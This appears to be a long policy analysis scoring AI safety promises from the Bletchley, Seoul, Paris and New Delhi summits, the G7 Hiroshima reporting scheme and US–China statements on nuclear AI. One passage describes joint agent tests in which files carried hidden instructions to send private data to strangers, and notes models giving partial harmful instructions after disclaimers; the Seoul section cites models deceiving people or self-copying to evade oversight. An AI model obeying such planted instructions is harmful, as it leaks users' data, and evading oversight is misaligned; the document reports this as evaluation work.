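| Promise | Who made it | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on frontier AI before the next summit | UK | 21 May 2024 | Delivered |
| Provide the secretariat | UK | None given | Delivered |
| Support the development of the report | 29 countries and the EU | None given; scored at the first full report | Delivered |
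| Sustain the shared understanding as capabilities increase | 29 countries and the EU | None given; scored at the second edition | Partly delivered |

A coder who does not accept an interim report would lower the first score to "partly delivered". The last score is "partly delivered" because the updates and the second edition appeared, but the United States did not support the second edition. The chair's statement also gave helping to inform policy as a purpose of the report. This is not a promise, but if a coder scored it anyway, the right entry would be "not observable".

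## Safety institutes, joint testing and risk thresholds after Bletchley and Seoul

Most governments had to make only one nomination to support the scientific report, but the other promises from Bletchley and Seoul required more. Governments said they would pay for public bodies able to test AI models, connect those bodies in a network, and work out when a model's risks become severe. Companies said they would publish and follow rules for their own most dangerous models.

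### The institutes and what they can demand

The testing promises come from a smaller session at Bletchley between ten countries, the EU and the heads of AI companies, without China. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". They also planned to share test results, when they safely could, with other countries where a company would release the model. Britain's first milestone for its new AI Safety Institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

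Britain would probably have set up an AI safety institute even without the Bletchley summit. According to the OECD (2026), the institute built on a Foundation Model Taskforce that had been running since April 2023, seven months before the summit. The summit's influence is easier to see abroad. The OECD describes the British institute as the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Australia, Kenya and the European Commission also have institutes or offices doing this work.

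Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British institute had no legal power to require access, and it still has none.

The American institute also depends on companies' consent, though more of them now give it. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before a release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory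 licensing. The order also gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, so it is unclear whether the institute's testers will get this access.

The European Commission's AI Office is the exception because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, and its powers do not come from the summit texts. The Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to manage those risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

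Three name changes in 2025 removed the word "safety", including those of the British and American institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February (the OECD says January). The OECD attributes the new name to a broader mandate covering safety and security, whereas UKTN's *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) treats it as a turn towards national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a browser. According to Simmons & Simmons, industry is to lead the development of those standards.

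The new names marked a retreat in tone, but CAISI had testing agreements with five developers in May 2026, up from two under its old name. The agreements are better evidence than the names of whether governments built the capacity to test models.

### The network and its three rounds of tests

In an annex to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The network launched in San Francisco six months later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten founding members, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul text, and Germany and Italy, which had signed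 it, had no institutes of their own among the members.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes call themselves "technical organisations", and the network has no authority over any company. The United States was its first chair, and its initial priorities were synthetic content, testing foundation models and assessing the risks of advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Britain became coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) links to a renewed emphasis on testing methods.

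The network's main joint product is three testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. A second round in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and the behaviour of models in ten languages, and a third in July 2025 covered agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies each member's role in all three and finds no published exercise after July 2025.

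*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' third round of joint testing. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singaporean strand, the participants assembled 158 tasks in English, translated them into eight other languages and gave them to two models acting as agents. The tools were simulated, so no real money could be stolen.

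Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, a user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless request. Two other models judged each attempt, and human annotators checked their judgements.

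The most useful finding Adan and colleagues report is that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Institutes want to use models as judges because people are slow and expensive, but large-scale safety tests that rely on them can't yet be trusted in those languages. A different problem had appeared in Kiswahili in the second round, when models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

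These contribute to a young science but put little pressure on developers. Seah and colleagues state that test results and model capabilities were not the primary focus. They identify the four models only by letter, size and whether the weights are open, so no company had to answer for a bad score.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, dropped out of the third round, the network's latest published test. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the second round, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on that round's multilingual tests, does not list it as one.

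Members also took part in different ways. At Bletchley, the governments said they would look to support safety testing capabilities in developing countries. Kenya is the only African member of the network, and in the third round its researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The institutes that led each round ran the tests and built the scoring tools. A lack of money doesn't fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The records also don't show whether either country wanted to run one.

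The two hypothetical coders described earlier disagreed about Bletchley's promise of an "internationally inclusive" research network. The network has ten members, most of them rich, out of 29 Bletchley participants, and China, India and Brazil are outside it. China has started to organise separately. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. "Partly delivered" is the fairest score for the Bletchley wording. The Seoul wording covered only "key partners", and governments met that standard.

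### The thresholds that governments did not produce

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made the most ambitious promise of the Seoul summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". As examples of dangerous capabilities, they said a model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

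The statement ties its deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, to a weaker phrase, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used firmer language. In it, the countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A coder working from the press release would look for agreed thresholds rather than only the proposals mentioned in the statement.

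No joint proposal appeared in public. In a consultation report from January 2025, weeks before the deadline, the Future Society and its partners were still calling on the summit's participants and the network of institutes to supply concrete thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published a month after the summit, cites that appeal and offers recommendations of its own. The overview *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) starts with the two Seoul texts and moves on to company frameworks, academic work and a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but it mentions no threshold that the Seoul governments produced.

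The difficulty was partly technical. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a biology student through the production of a known pathogen. A risk threshold describes how much expected harm is too much, such as a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but the result doesn't show how likely harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after Seoul, noted that companies were increasingly choosing capability thresholds and that it was unclear whether these kept risk acceptable. To set risk thresholds, 27 governments would have had to agree on how much risk the public should bear.

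The ministers also made nobody responsible for fulfilling their promise on risk thresholds. Unlike the scientific report, that work had no chair, secretariat or sponsor.

"Not delivered" seems right, despite two objections. Governments may have exchanged drafts privately, since proposals "for consideration" need not be public, but 22 months after the deadline a serious draft would probably have left some trace in the specialist literature. A stricter coder might exclude the sentence because an "ambition" is not a commitment. But it specifies actors, an action and a date, and most sentences in these texts do not specify all three. Excluding it would also raise the success rate by removing the clearest failure from the record.

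### The companies' safety frameworks

The sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

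Ten of the sixteen published a framework by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI published no framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document deals with severe risks from frontier models.

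The more common figure is twelve frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed twelve in March 2025, but two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. Four companies joined late, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The publication rate is therefore 10 of 16 (63 percent) for the original signatories and 12 of 20 (60 percent) for all signatories. Dividing twelve by sixteen gives 75 percent, which is wrong because it counts frameworks from companies outside the original sixteen.

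The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and found a lower rate of compliance. Six of them (38 percent) had fulfilled every component of the promise, and the other ten, including Meta and xAI, had not. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). So at most seven of the sixteen companies published a first framework because of the promise. That is still a respectable number. A fixed date, a public list of names and the prospect of embarrassment at a summit probably did get several reluctant companies to put something in writing.

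Governments did very little about the companies that missed the deadline. The commitments contain no penalty or procedure for such cases, and there is no public sign that Britain or South Korea named the companies, removed them from the list or asked them for an explanation. Nonprofits checked which companies had complied. METR's list, as updated by December 2025, showed that the same eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework. Three of the eight are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says all eight failed to honour their commitment.

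Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a field only a few years old. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

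At Seoul, the companies agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies also agreed to explain publicly any change of approach, but the study found that some revised frameworks contain weaker commitments than the originals, without a clear justification.

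The promise not to build or release a model above the risk threshold is the only real behavioural constraint in the Seoul texts, and outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep it. The companies set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. An outsider may notice that a company has delayed a release, but usually can't tell whether the reason was a threshold, a technical fault or a commercial calculation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow even the ordinary provisions of their own frameworks, and recommends outside reviews. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

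Legislators have since turned part of the voluntary scheme into law. Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the Seoul commitments helped to bring about these laws, the laws may turn out to be their most important consequence. The summit's influence is uncertain, however, because three leading developers already had frameworks that legislators could have copied.

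### Paris, New Delhi and the price of a larger table

The thresholds and frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but its French hosts had shifted the focus to investment, public-interest AI and energy use. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the meeting pivoted "to boosterism", away from the caution of the earlier summits.

About 60 countries supported the closing statement in Paris. Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States did not, although both had supported earlier summit statements. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China, which along with the United States matters most for frontier AI, signed in Paris after attending the Seoul summit without signing the declaration or the ministerial statement.

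A year later, 91 countries and international organisations joined the New Delhi Declaration. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, the participants recognise that people need affordable connectivity to use AI, highlight open-source applications and call for removing structural barriers to innovation. Hardly any of those phrases would pass the Toronto verb test, and the summary gives no deadlines.

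Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a briefing from the Oxford Martin School, credit the summits with growing participation and with announcing hosts as far ahead as 2028. But they believe the summits' long-term effect on policy is limited because each host still sets its own agenda, the secretariat is improvised and the governance is informal. They propose two tracks of participation, a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, so that the larger public event does not crowd out work on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, whose own report came out of the original, narrower summit format, is a co-author.

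There is a good case for including more countries. A handful of rich countries can't claim to govern a technology that everyone will use, and the governments they leave out have different priorities. In the consultations for the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant saw the UN meeting as the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. That argument applies at least as well to New Delhi.

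Wider membership can also improve safety work. The joint tests were weakest in languages spoken mainly outside the countries that ran them. Native speakers caught errors in these languages that English-speaking institutes alone might have missed.

The 27 countries and the EU that promised to propose thresholds had nine months to do so before Paris and didn't, so the newcomers did not cause that failure either. The network has only ten members, yet it has published no new joint exercise since July 2025. The small format was better at getting specific promises from governments than at getting governments to carry out the difficult ones.

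Still, the New Delhi statements are too vague for anyone to judge whether they have been broken, as outsiders could with the promises made in Seoul. One can want India, Kenya and Brazil included in the talks and still regret that change. A two-track format might restore some of the precision, if the United States wanted to join the frontier track. There are reasons to doubt that it would, since it refused to sign in Paris and did not take part in the third round of testing, though CAISI's new agreements with developers show that it is still interested in testing.

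### Scores

The scores below are as of December 2026. The network of institutes appears twice because governments promised one at both Bletchley and Seoul, but it should be counted only once in a success rate. The British milestone is scored as delivered because the institute co-led a joint test in November 2024. The Paris row is scored as "not observable" because the central promise describes a quality AI should have and includes no action to check.

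| Promise | Who made it | Deadline or scoring date | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an evaluation process in time for the models of 2024 | UK | End of 2024 | Output | Delivered |
| Invest in public capability for testing | 10 countries and the EU | None given; scored at the network's launch | Output | Partly delivered |
| Share test results with countries where the model will be released | 10 countries and the EU | None given; scored now | Output | Not observable |
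| Support an internationally inclusive research network | 28 countries and the EU | None given; scored at the end of 2024 | Output | Partly delivered |
| Develop a network of institutes among key partners | 10 countries and the EU | None given; scored at the end of 2024 | Output | Delivered |
| Share best practices and datasets, and collaborate on testing guidelines | 27 countries and the EU | None given; scored now | Output | Partly delivered |
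| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | 10 February 2025 | Output | Not delivered |
| Publish a safety framework | 16 companies | 10 February 2025 | Output | Partly delivered |
| Explain changes of approach in public | 16 companies | Continuing; scored at December 2025 | Output | Partly delivered |
| Withhold a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | 16 companies | Continuing | Behavioural constraint | Not observable |
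| Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | None given; scored at the New Delhi summit | Unlabelled | Not observable |
| Widen access to AI | 91 countries and organisations | None given; to be scored at the next summit | Unlabelled | Not yet due |

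## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting scheme

After the Seoul summit, nonprofits had to check which companies had published a safety framework. For its Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asked the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, to collect reports from companies. The OECD had published 60 reports by the end of November 2026. That total is a poor guide to how much of the AI industry the scheme covers, because two of the reports came from a preparatory school in South Korea and none came from Meta.

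### What the G7 asked for

The code asks developers to take 11 actions, including assessing risks, labelling AI-made content, sharing information, adopting risk-management policies, carrying out safety research, applying AI to global challenges and helping to write technical standards. None of the actions has a deadline or a measurable target, so a company can report that it carries out safety research whether it has two safety researchers or two hundred.

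States endorse the code without taking on any of this work. Japan set up a Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process, and CAIDP counted 66 member countries and regions in March 2026. Members are not required to make companies follow the code.

### How the G7 added monitoring

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento promised tools for monitoring the code, but only among organisations that "will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it on 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the participants included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI auditing.

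The scheme opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen companies had committed to take part. Twelve of them were among the 19 organisations in the first batch of reports, and the report from the thirteenth, Amazon, appeared on 31 October.

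Later arrivals brought the first round to 25 reports by the end of the year. Studies of that round use smaller numbers because they stopped counting earlier. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, from September 2025, covers 20 reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed 24. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

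On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting scheme, with a simpler form meant to attract smaller companies. In its launch notice, the OECD (2026) encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next review. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, though some may have arrived after 1 September. The OECD has since moved the cut-off for the review to 15 January 2027. Four more reports appeared in November, bringing the year's total so far to 35.

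The number of reports rose from 25 to 31, but only 16 of the first 25 organisations reported again. Nine of the 15 newcomers in the October batch were French. France chaired the G7 that year, and no French organisation had reported in the first round. The newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers.

The OECD's launch notice names about 55 organisations that had promised to report under the new version of the scheme, but by 30 November only about 20 of them had done so. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not.

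### What a report contains and who checks it

In the first version, organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance and incidents, content labelling, safety research, and benefits to society. Submissions had no page limit. Anthropic's was 10 pages and Microsoft's was 60, according to a table compiled by Bogen and colleagues.

The reports are hard to compare, partly because the organisations did not all describe the same thing. Thirteen of the 24 wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some reported as developers and others as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their own work or products. Version 2.0 addresses this by giving each role its own questions and adding tick boxes to several free-text answers.

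It is unclear who reads the reports. Bogen and colleagues think they could be useful to business customers, researchers and policymakers, and recommend that the scheme specify its audience. About half of their 110 survey respondents were familiar with the scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness is probably lower among ordinary buyers of AI.

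The OECD does not check whether a report is true. The rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* require each organisation to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting out of line with its own report, or letting more than a year pass without a new one. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for inaccuracies. A removed organisation loses only its name and logo on a web page, and a developer that never reports faces no penalty.

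The OECD has not strictly enforced the yearly deadline. By the end of November 2026, nine first-round reporters had gone more than a year without filing again, and their old reports were still on the OECD's website. The launch notice for version 2.0 only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

### One answer from Anthropic

One question is about how an organisation tests a model, for example by red-teaming, before the model moves beyond development. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers only by referring readers to a section on risk assessments in the company's online Transparency Hub.

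A reader can check that this section exists and compare the tests Anthropic describes there with the documents the company publishes when it releases a model. The answer doesn't show whether Anthropic ran those tests on every model, what the results were, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release. Anthropic can also edit the linked page at any time, so someone reading it in 2026 can't be sure it matches what the company reported in April 2025.

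The next question is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and Anthropic answered "Yes". A company could truthfully give that answer whether it read one incident report a year or hundreds.

Anthropic does not seem unusually secretive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI developers, gave it the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. Bogen and colleagues found that other developers of large models also relied heavily on their own published documents. They suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may put less detail in the form because they prefer to manage their own disclosures.

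More detailed answers make it easier to hold a company to what it said. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company classifies risks by summarising its internal rules, including a requirement for safeguards on any model that scores "High" for capability. Readers can compare this summary with OpenAI's next report even if the company rewrites the rules in the meantime.

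### Which leading developers reported

This section measures coverage by looking for reports from the thirteen companies below, which build many of the best-known general-purpose models.

| Developer | Country | 2025 round | 2026 round, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Probably |
| Meta | US | No | No |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes |
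| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | US | No | No |
| Cohere | Canada | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | China | Not eligible | Not eligible |

If Google is counted in 2026, five of the thirteen leading developers (38 percent) reported in each round, even though the total number of reports rose.

To be eligible, an organisation must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups. Without the four Chinese companies, the rate is five in nine, or 56 percent. This is the better measure of how well the scheme attracts companies that could join, while the lower rate, which includes the Chinese companies, better shows how much of the industry the scheme covers. Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone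 can download.

The sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments provide a check on this choice of developers, because nobody picked them with the OECD scheme in mind. Five of the sixteen (31 percent) reported in each round.

The companies that took part probably have stronger practices than those that did not, since companies with weaker practices have more to lose by describing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three developers with the best grades from the Future of Life Institute, all took part in the first round. The published reports therefore probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

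### Did the scheme change what companies do?

According to the OECD's 2025 analysis, many of the organisations it covered used red-teaming and AI tools to test their systems, and developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly informed clients through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical means of marking content.

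According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported in 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than the model alone. These gaps are mildly reassuring about the quality of the answers, since companies that only wanted to look good could have claimed every practice.

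Most of the practices companies reported seem to predate the reporting scheme. The first reports came out within about two months of its launch, too soon for companies to have built the governance systems they described. Companies may have adopted some of those practices in response to the code itself, which was then 18 months old. But there are no comparable reports from before the code, so nobody can measure its effect.

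Legal duties also explain some of what companies now report. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French nonprofit CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. Eighty percent of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, but only 58 percent of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that complies with EU law can reuse much of its evidence in its G7 report, so the G7 scheme may prompt little further change.

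There is some evidence of a smaller effect inside companies. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. These accounts come from volunteers, but they are believable, because answering 39 questions about a large company will usually reveal disagreements between departments.

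A better test would compare the 2025 and 2026 reports of the 16 organisations that filed both. It would not be easy, because the questionnaire changed between rounds, and Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do.

### Is voluntary disclosure worth having?

Supporters can point out that no other international scheme collects this kind of information from so many countries in one public place. A small company can see how Microsoft organises its risk management, and a customer can ask a supplier why its answers are less detailed than a competitor's. Bogen and colleagues criticise the scheme but consider it a significant advance. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, so its favourable overall verdict deserves a little more caution than its complaints about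 vague answers.

Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. They have a point, because if nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But companies with good practices gain little from reporting if outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with bad ones. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state in their reports which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, and what they found. That seems better than ranking, because it would reward companies for accepting checks rather than for writing well.

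Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force set up to develop the reporting scheme filed a report in the first round. CAIDP, one of the outside partners supporting the process, welcomed the first reports. But it also told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

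The leaders have since paid the process less attention. In an annex to their 2025 Kananaskis statement on AI, they said they planned to use its outcomes to foster trust. They did not mention it in their texts at Évian in June 2026, only weeks after the OECD had launched version 2.0 of the reporting scheme alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. OECD staff can run the scheme without further summit statements, but companies such as Meta and xAI have less reason to join now that the leaders no longer mention it.

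### Scores

The scores below are as of December 2026. The 11 actions count as a promise only for companies that joined the scheme, because the OECD lists organisations that commit to the code and complete a report. The pledges to use version 2.0 are "not yet due" because the OECD extended its deadline. With a deadline of 1 September, they would be "partly delivered".

| Promise | Who made it | Deadline or scoring date | Type | Score |
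|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop tools to monitor the use of the code | G7 governments | None given; scored at the launch in February 2025 | Output | Delivered |
| Report under the first version | 13 companies | 15 April 2025 | Output | Partly delivered |
| Report under version 2.0 | About 55 organisations | 15 January 2027 | Output | Not yet due |
| Carry out the code's 11 actions | Companies in the scheme | Continuing | Unlabelled | Not observable |

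## US–China statements on nuclear weapons, military AI and AI incidents

In Lima in November 2024, and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, the American and Chinese governments made promises about nuclear launch decisions, military operations and AI emergencies. Neither government publishes much about these promises, whereas the G7 scheme produces public reports. For most of the promises, outsiders can check little more than whether the two governments' accounts match.

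### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. Their governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to ...".

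The Chinese readout contains the same commitment but uses a different verb. In the English version that Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua attaches the nuclear clause to a longer sentence about cooperation on AI, so a translator probably chose the verb.

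The Chinese foreign ministry published a second account the next day, and its passage on AI is closer to the American readout than the first account was.

| Point | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address the risks of AI systems and make AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
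| Develop military AI prudently and responsibly | Yes | No | Yes |

*Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), an English version that China's Ministry of Commerce posted six days after the meeting, omits the same two points as the first readout. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes both, though it is the less prominent text. A coder who read only the other two texts would wrongly conclude that only the Americans thought they had agreed on military AI.

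In all three accounts, the wording on nuclear weapons doesn't specify that humans should keep control from AI, but its place in a passage about AI makes this fairly clear. Xinhua's short notice *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes it explicit, adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

The promise is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system reads radar and satellite data, reports incoming missiles, and recommends a response. The president has six minutes and no other source of information, and gives the order. This would not break the promise, because a human controlled the decision, even though the AI system shaped nearly everything the president knew.

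### What each government was already doing

American policy already required more than Biden promised Xi in Lima. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes a framework the Biden administration issued in October 2024, three weeks before Lima. It banned using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Officials could not waive the ban. "Informing" would cover at least part of the radar example, which the Lima sentence does not cover. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had used much the same language as the framework.

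China's earlier position is harder to establish. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but that pledge doesn't address whether a human must make the decision to launch. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before the meeting. China had also declined that autumn to endorse a multilateral text from Seoul that covered human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier.

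The Lima meeting may therefore have changed what China was willing to say in public. There is much less reason to think it changed what either country did with its weapons, since Sullivan told the same reporters that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

### Why outsiders cannot check the promise

The Lima statement provides for no inspection or exchange of data. Arms control inspectors can use satellites to count missile silos, but not to examine the software in a command bunker. To prove its compliance, a government would have to reveal information about its launch procedures, which nuclear powers keep secret because an enemy who understood them could try to disrupt them.

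The promise is also to refrain from doing something, so each quiet year is consistent with both full compliance and a secret automated system that has never had occasion to fire. A leak or a defector might reveal a breach, but the absence of leaks is very weak evidence of compliance. As the radar example suggests, even the people in the room may not be able to tell whether a human made the decision or just signed off on a machine's.

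Outsiders can usefully check published policy, such as laws and military directives, but they can't tell from it what a government does in practice. A government can keep a rule on paper and ignore it, or drop the rule without changing its practice.

Even if a forecaster could see that both countries had kept the promise, it would hardly affect the forecast for their next one. Suppose a dependable government keeps 90 percent of its costly promises and an undependable one keeps 30 percent. A forecaster who starts at even odds and sees a government keep one costly promise should raise the chance that it is dependable from 50 to 75 percent, because a dependable government was three times as likely to do it. Both kinds of government would almost certainly refuse to let software launch their nuclear weapons, promise or no promise. Seeing them refuse leaves the chance at 50 percent. (The figures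 are invented, but the point holds for any promise with little counterfactual effect.)

### Sullivan's case for an easy first step

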